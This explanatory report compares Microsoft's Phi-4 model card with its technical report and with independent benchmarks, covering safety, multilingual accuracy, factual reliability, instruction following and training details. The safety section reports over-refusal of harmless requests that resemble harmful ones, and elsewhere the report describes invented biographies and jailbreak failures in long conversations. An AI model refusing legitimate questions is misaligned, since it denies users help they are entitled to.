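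Outside tests support some of Microsoft's claims about Phi-4 and weaken others. In August 2026 Deniz and colleagues gave it 99.0 out of 100 for safety alignment, which mainly measures whether a model handles harmful requests properly. Of the leading models they listed, only Claude 3.5 did better. Phi-4 averaged just 56.8 for resistance to jailbreaks, and its scores on the three tests ranged from 10 to 96, so Microsoft's finding of strong defenses holds only for some kinds of attack. The 56.8 average was ordinary for a model of its time and slightly above GPT-4o's 51.4, but Claude 4.5 reached 98.5.

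Phi-4 can also be too cautious. It scored only 62 on a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so a legal or health product built on it might refuse legitimate questions. Its fairness score of 72.0 was better than GPT-4o's 67.5, though none of the fairness tests involved choosing tenants.

The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) notes that Microsoft found differences between groups in how Phi-4 classified toxic language, and that Phi-4-reasoning narrowed some of these differences. In *SafetyFlow* (2025), the smaller Phi-4-mini performed worst on bias out of seven areas, although its overall rate of harmful answers, 5.23%, was the second lowest among 20 models. This is only indirect evidence about Phi-4.

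Long conversations are a larger problem. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a study by Cisco, which sells AI security products, reported that Phi-4 failed 6.35% of single-turn tests and 54.20% of multi-turn tests. Microsoft acknowledges in the technical report that it tuned Phi-4 for single questions. Microsoft advises developers in the Phi-4-mini card to consider limiting the number of turns, because answers can become repetitive or inconsistent in very long chats. The Phi-4 card doesn't include this advice, but developers building public chatbots on Phi-4 would be wise to follow it.

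## Stated limitations compared with the technical report

In the last part of the Phi-4 card, Microsoft lists five limitations:

- Phi-4 performs worse in languages other than English, and perhaps in varieties of English that are rarer in its training data than standard American English.
- It may misrepresent groups of people, leave some out or reinforce stereotypes.
- It may produce offensive content, so sensitive uses need extra safeguards.
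- It can produce nonsense, or plausible statements that are false or outdated.
- Its training in code centers on Python and a few common packages, so users should check other code by hand.

These five limitations also appear, almost word for word, in the earlier card for Microsoft's *Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct*, a smaller model from June 2024. For Phi-4, Microsoft added one sentence, that the model "is not intended to support multilingual use". The list is therefore a general caution about the Phi family and may not cover the worst problems Microsoft found in Phi-4.

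The technical report has a section on weaknesses, with examples from Phi-4. It matches the card on stereotypes and offensive content. Microsoft writes that training and careful data selection reduced these problems but did not solve them. The two documents differ more on languages, facts and code, and most on how well Phi-4 follows instructions, which is not among the card's five limitations.

### The benchmark table

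The table below shows the seven benchmarks in the card, with four of the six models that Microsoft compared with Phi-4. The last row, IFEval, appears only in the technical report. Higher scores are better.

| Benchmark | Skill tested | Phi-4 | Phi-3 14B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge of many subjects | 84.8 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 86.3 | 88.1 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 56.1 | 31.2 | 42.9 | 49.1 | 50.6 |
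| MATH | Competition mathematics | 80.4 | 44.6 | 75.6 | 66.3 | 74.6 |
| MGSM | Grade-school math in several languages | 80.6 | 53.5 | 79.6 | 89.1 | 90.4 |
| HumanEval | Short Python functions | 82.6 | 67.8 | 72.1 | 78.9 | 90.6 |
| DROP | Reading and reasoning | 75.5 | 68.3 | 85.5 | 90.2 | 80.9 |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 3.0 | 7.6 | 5.4 | 20.9 | 39.4 |
| IFEval | Obeying checkable instructions | 63.0 | 57.9 | 78.7 | 89.3 | 84.8 |

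Phi-4 has the best scores in the card on GPQA and MATH, ahead of much larger models. Its lead over Llama 3.3 on HumanEval is doubtful because Meta reports a score of 88 for Llama, which would put Llama ahead. Phi-4 would still lead on MATH if Meta's figure of 77 for Llama were used.

Microsoft recommends Phi-4 for reasoning, but on DROP, the only benchmark that the card labels "Reasoning", Phi-4 beats only its predecessor. According to the technical report, its DROP score fell from 86.1 to 75.5 in the last round of training. Microsoft believes that simple-evals understates Phi-4's ability on DROP, but the report offers no evidence for this.

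The card probably has no IFEval row because it includes only simple-evals results, while Microsoft ran IFEval and the other omitted tests described here with different tools. An attempt to hide a bad result is less likely, because the card also omits results that favor Phi-4. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Phi-4 scored 70.4 and Llama 3.3 scored 64.4. The card also leaves out the American high-school math contests of November 2024, which took place after Microsoft had collected its training data. Phi-4 averaged more than 89 points out of 150 on them and beat several larger models, which is good evidence that it had not simply memorized old problems.

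### Languages other than English

Microsoft did more to prepare Phi-4 for languages other than English than the card suggests. According to the technical report, it chose a new tokenizer "for better multilingual support". It also collected text in languages including German, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Italian, Hindi and Japanese, and fine-tuned the model on data in 40 languages.

The card gives a multilingual share of 8%, which is almost 800 billion tokens if the figure refers to training tokens. A user noted in a question to Microsoft that the share was 10% for Phi-3-medium, whose card was tagged as multilingual (bofenghuang, in *Clarification about multilingual training data*). The Phi-4 card is tagged as English only.

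Phi-4 scores 80.6 on MGSM, 27 points above Phi-3 14B and slightly above Qwen 2.5 14B. However, the score is an average across languages, so it can be high even if the model is weak in one of them, and a model can solve grade-school math problems with a fairly small vocabulary.

Independent tests show large differences in accuracy between languages. In *MMLU-ProX*, Xuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 36 models the same difficult multiple-choice questions in 29 languages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Phi-4 and Llama 3.3, which has five times as many parameters.

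| Language | Phi-4 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 71.5 | 65.7 |
| Russian | 65.2 | 61.1 |
| German | 64.1 | 59.8 |
| Spanish | 59.6 | 61.5 |
| Hindi | 47.8 | 55.4 |
| Swahili | 35.2 | 49.0 |
| Telugu | 24.1 | 47.9 |
| Wolof | 8.1 | 28.5 |
| Average of all 29 | 49.9 | 55.8 |

Phi-4 beats Llama by about six points in English but trails it by about six on average across languages. In Wolof it scores below the roughly 10% expected from random guessing among ten options. The languages Microsoft names in the technical report don't reliably predict these results. Phi-4's best non-English language is Russian, which the report doesn't name, and its score in Hindi, which the report does name, is 24 points below its English score. Claude Sonnet 3.7 translated the questions, and human experts checked only samples in 15 languages, so translation errors may account for some of the gaps.

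The quality of Phi-4's translations into a language gives a rough indication of its ability in that language. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.94 between Phi-4's scores on reading questions in 115 languages and the quality of its translations into them. A developer who can't find a benchmark in the right language could therefore start by having Phi-4 translate some sentences and asking a native speaker to judge them.

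The card correctly warns that Phi-4 performs worse in languages other than English, but it doesn't say how much worse. The drop ranges from modest in German to disabling in Wolof. "Not intended" is best read as describing what Microsoft supports, since Phi-4 is clearly usable in several languages. Microsoft lists 23 supported languages for Phi-4-mini, a much smaller model, although that model's card reports an MGSM score of only 63.9. Microsoft tested the two models with different tools, so their scores are only roughly comparable.

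### Invented facts and the SimpleQA score

In the card, Microsoft warns that language models in general can fabricate content. The technical report describes how Phi-4 does this. The model sometimes invents a biography when asked "Who is X?", where X is a plausible human name. Before Microsoft trained it to decline such questions, it almost never answered that it didn't know, even when asked for the 297th highest-ranked tennis player.

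To teach Phi-4 to decline questions it could not answer, Microsoft tested it several times on each of a set of trivia questions to see which ones it could answer. GPT-4o then wrote correct answers, polite refusals and "bogus" variants of the questions that nobody could answer, for example by replacing a famous name with a random one. Microsoft trained Phi-4 to give the correct answer where it had usually been right, and to decline where it had usually been wrong or the question was bogus.

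This training helps to explain the score of 3.0 on SimpleQA, the lowest of the seven models in the card. The benchmark's score, called F1, combines two percentages: the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, and the share of its attempted answers that are correct. The formula is twice their product divided by their sum. Microsoft illustrates the effect with a made-up example:

- A model that always guesses gets 6% right and 94% wrong. Both percentages are 6%, so the score is 2 × 0.06 × 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.06) = 0.06, or 6%.
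- After training, the model gets 3% right and 3% wrong, and declines the other 94%. It is right on 3% of all questions and 50% of those it attempts, so the score is 2 × 0.03 × 0.50 / (0.03 + 0.50) ≈ 0.057. Microsoft gives this as 5.6%.

The model now gives 3 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 94, but its score is slightly lower. Most users would prefer this version, and Microsoft argues for the same reason that Phi-4 behaves better on SimpleQA than Qwen 2.5 14B, which scored 5.4.

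The argument is sound, but by the same formula, a score of 3.0 still means that Phi-4 answered just 1.5% to 3% of the questions correctly, depending on how many it attempted. The card gives only the score, so a reader can't tell whether Phi-4 declined the remaining questions or answered them wrongly. A developer who tests Phi-4 on facts should count wrong answers and refusals separately.

Microsoft attributes the factual errors to the model's size, but the choice of training data probably contributed too. In a trial with smaller models, a mixture that favored synthetic data and filtered web pages scored 6.9 points higher on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, than the mixture Microsoft chose for Phi-4. The two mixtures had the same average score across eight benchmarks, but the chosen one did better on code and mathematics.

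Phi-4 answers much more accurately when it is given the relevant documents. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* includes results on Kitab, a benchmark that asks for books meeting a condition, such as those an author wrote in a certain decade. Without source material, only 19.3% of the books Phi-4 listed were correct. With source material in the prompt, 88.5% were correct, slightly better than GPT-4o's 84.7%. Phi-4 does less well when it has to find the answer among many documents. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* includes a test with shuffled Wikipedia passages, in which Phi-4 came last of five models, scoring 58.1 against GPT-4o's 66.9.

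In the cards for Phi-3-mini and Phi-4-mini, Microsoft warns that the model lacks the capacity to store much factual knowledge and suggests adding a search engine. The Phi-4 card, which came between them, has no such passage, although it recommends retrieval in general terms.

### Following instructions

Microsoft claims "precise instruction adherence" in the card, but in the technical report it calls strict instruction following "a real weakness of our model". Phi-4 may depart from the instructions when a user asks for a strict table format, a specific bullet structure or a precise style.

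The evidence comes from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that software can check, such as a word limit. Phi-4 scored 63.0, above Phi-3 14B (57.9) but far below Qwen 2.5 14B (78.7), a model of the same size. The other four models in the comparison scored between 80.0 and 89.3.

Phi-4's IFEval score was 66.2 after supervised fine-tuning. It fell to 63.0 in the first round of preference optimization, one of the methods that the card credits with ensuring adherence to instructions, and did not recover in the second. Chance may explain part of this small drop, since IFEval has only about 500 prompts, but the training in the first round makes a real decline plausible. Microsoft looked for single tokens that sharply changed Phi-4's chance of reaching a correct answer, and trained the model to prefer the helpful ones. The examples were almost all multiple-choice questions,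 mathematics and code, with no category for formatting. Phi-4's MMLU-Pro score rose from 61.9 to 70.0 in the same round.

The card's praise for "precise instruction adherence" predates Phi-4. The same phrase appears in NVIDIA's *Phi-3 Medium-128K-Instruct Model Card*, a copy of the card for Phi-4's predecessor, which did even worse on IFEval. Microsoft's earlier *phi-2* card was more cautious. It lists "Unreliable Responses to Instruction" as a limitation because Phi-2 had no training in following instructions. Microsoft later added such training to its models and dropped the warning, although the problem remained to a lesser degree.

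A second measurement by Microsoft, in the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, gave Phi-4 almost the same IFEval score, an average of 62.3 over three runs. Phi-4-reasoning, which Microsoft made by training Phi-4 further on worked solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 83.4, slightly above GPT-4o at 81.8. The weakness is therefore not inevitable in a model with 14 billion parameters. However, Phi-4-reasoning takes more time and computing power to answer because it writes out long chains of reasoning.

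This weakness affects even cautious uses of Phi-4. If the rental company in the earlier example used the model only to extract incomes and move-in dates, its software would still need each answer in a fixed format. The software should check every answer and reject those that don't fit.

### The sentence about Python

In the card, Microsoft claims that most of Phi-4's training data "is based in Python" and uses a few common packages, including `math` and `random`. Read literally, this is almost certainly false, because code in all programming languages made up 20% of the training tokens, according to the technical report. Even if all of that code were Python, the claim would be true only if most of the synthetic data, which also covers mathematics, science and general knowledge, were Python too.

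The sentence goes back to Phi-1, Microsoft's small 2023 model for basic Python programming. In that model's card, Microsoft reported that 99.8% of the Python scripts in the fine-tuning data used only six packages, and advised users to check code that used others. For Phi-1.5, Microsoft first claimed that almost all the code in the dataset was Python, but Suriya Gunasekar, one of the developers, later deleted the claim and kept only the advice. Microsoft restored the claim in the Phi-2 card and broadened it to cover the majority of the training data. It then repeated this version for Phi-3, Phi-4 and Phi-4-mini, changing little more than the model's name.

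Microsoft probably means that most of the code is Python. That may be true, but the technical report gives a breakdown by programming language only for the first round of preference optimization, not for the main training data. That round had 16,080 Python examples and 21,806 in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript and Rust combined, so Python made up 42% of the code examples, which is not a majority.

The advice to check other code by hand is still sensible. HumanEval tests only Python, so the card gives no evidence of how well Phi-4 writes code in other languages. The six packages Microsoft names all come with Python, but most professional programs also use outside packages, so the warning, read literally, applies to most of the code a company would want Phi-4 to write.

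### Details in only one of the documents

Besides Phi-4's tuning for single questions, the technical report describes two weaknesses that the card leaves out. Phi-4 can make simple reasoning mistakes, such as answering that 9.9 is smaller than 9.11. It also sometimes gives long answers to easy questions, because its training data contains many step-by-step solutions. These take more time to generate, which matters because Microsoft recommends Phi-4 for products that need quick responses.

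The card includes details of the training run that are missing from the technical report. Microsoft used 1,920 Nvidia H100 graphics processors for 21 days in October and November 2024. Together with the earlier estimate of 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, these figures imply that each processor ran at about a quarter of its maximum speed, which is plausible for a large training run. The card also lists 9.8 trillion training tokens, which the report rounds to about 10 trillion.

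The most useful of these details is the June 2024 cutoff for public data, which matches the collection date in the data summary. The technical report implies only that Microsoft had all its data before the November 2024 math contests. Developers can use the cutoff to judge how much the card's warning about "outdated" information matters. By December 2026, Phi-4's public data was about two and a half years old, so developers need to supply anything newer themselves, including changes to laws, prices and software packages.
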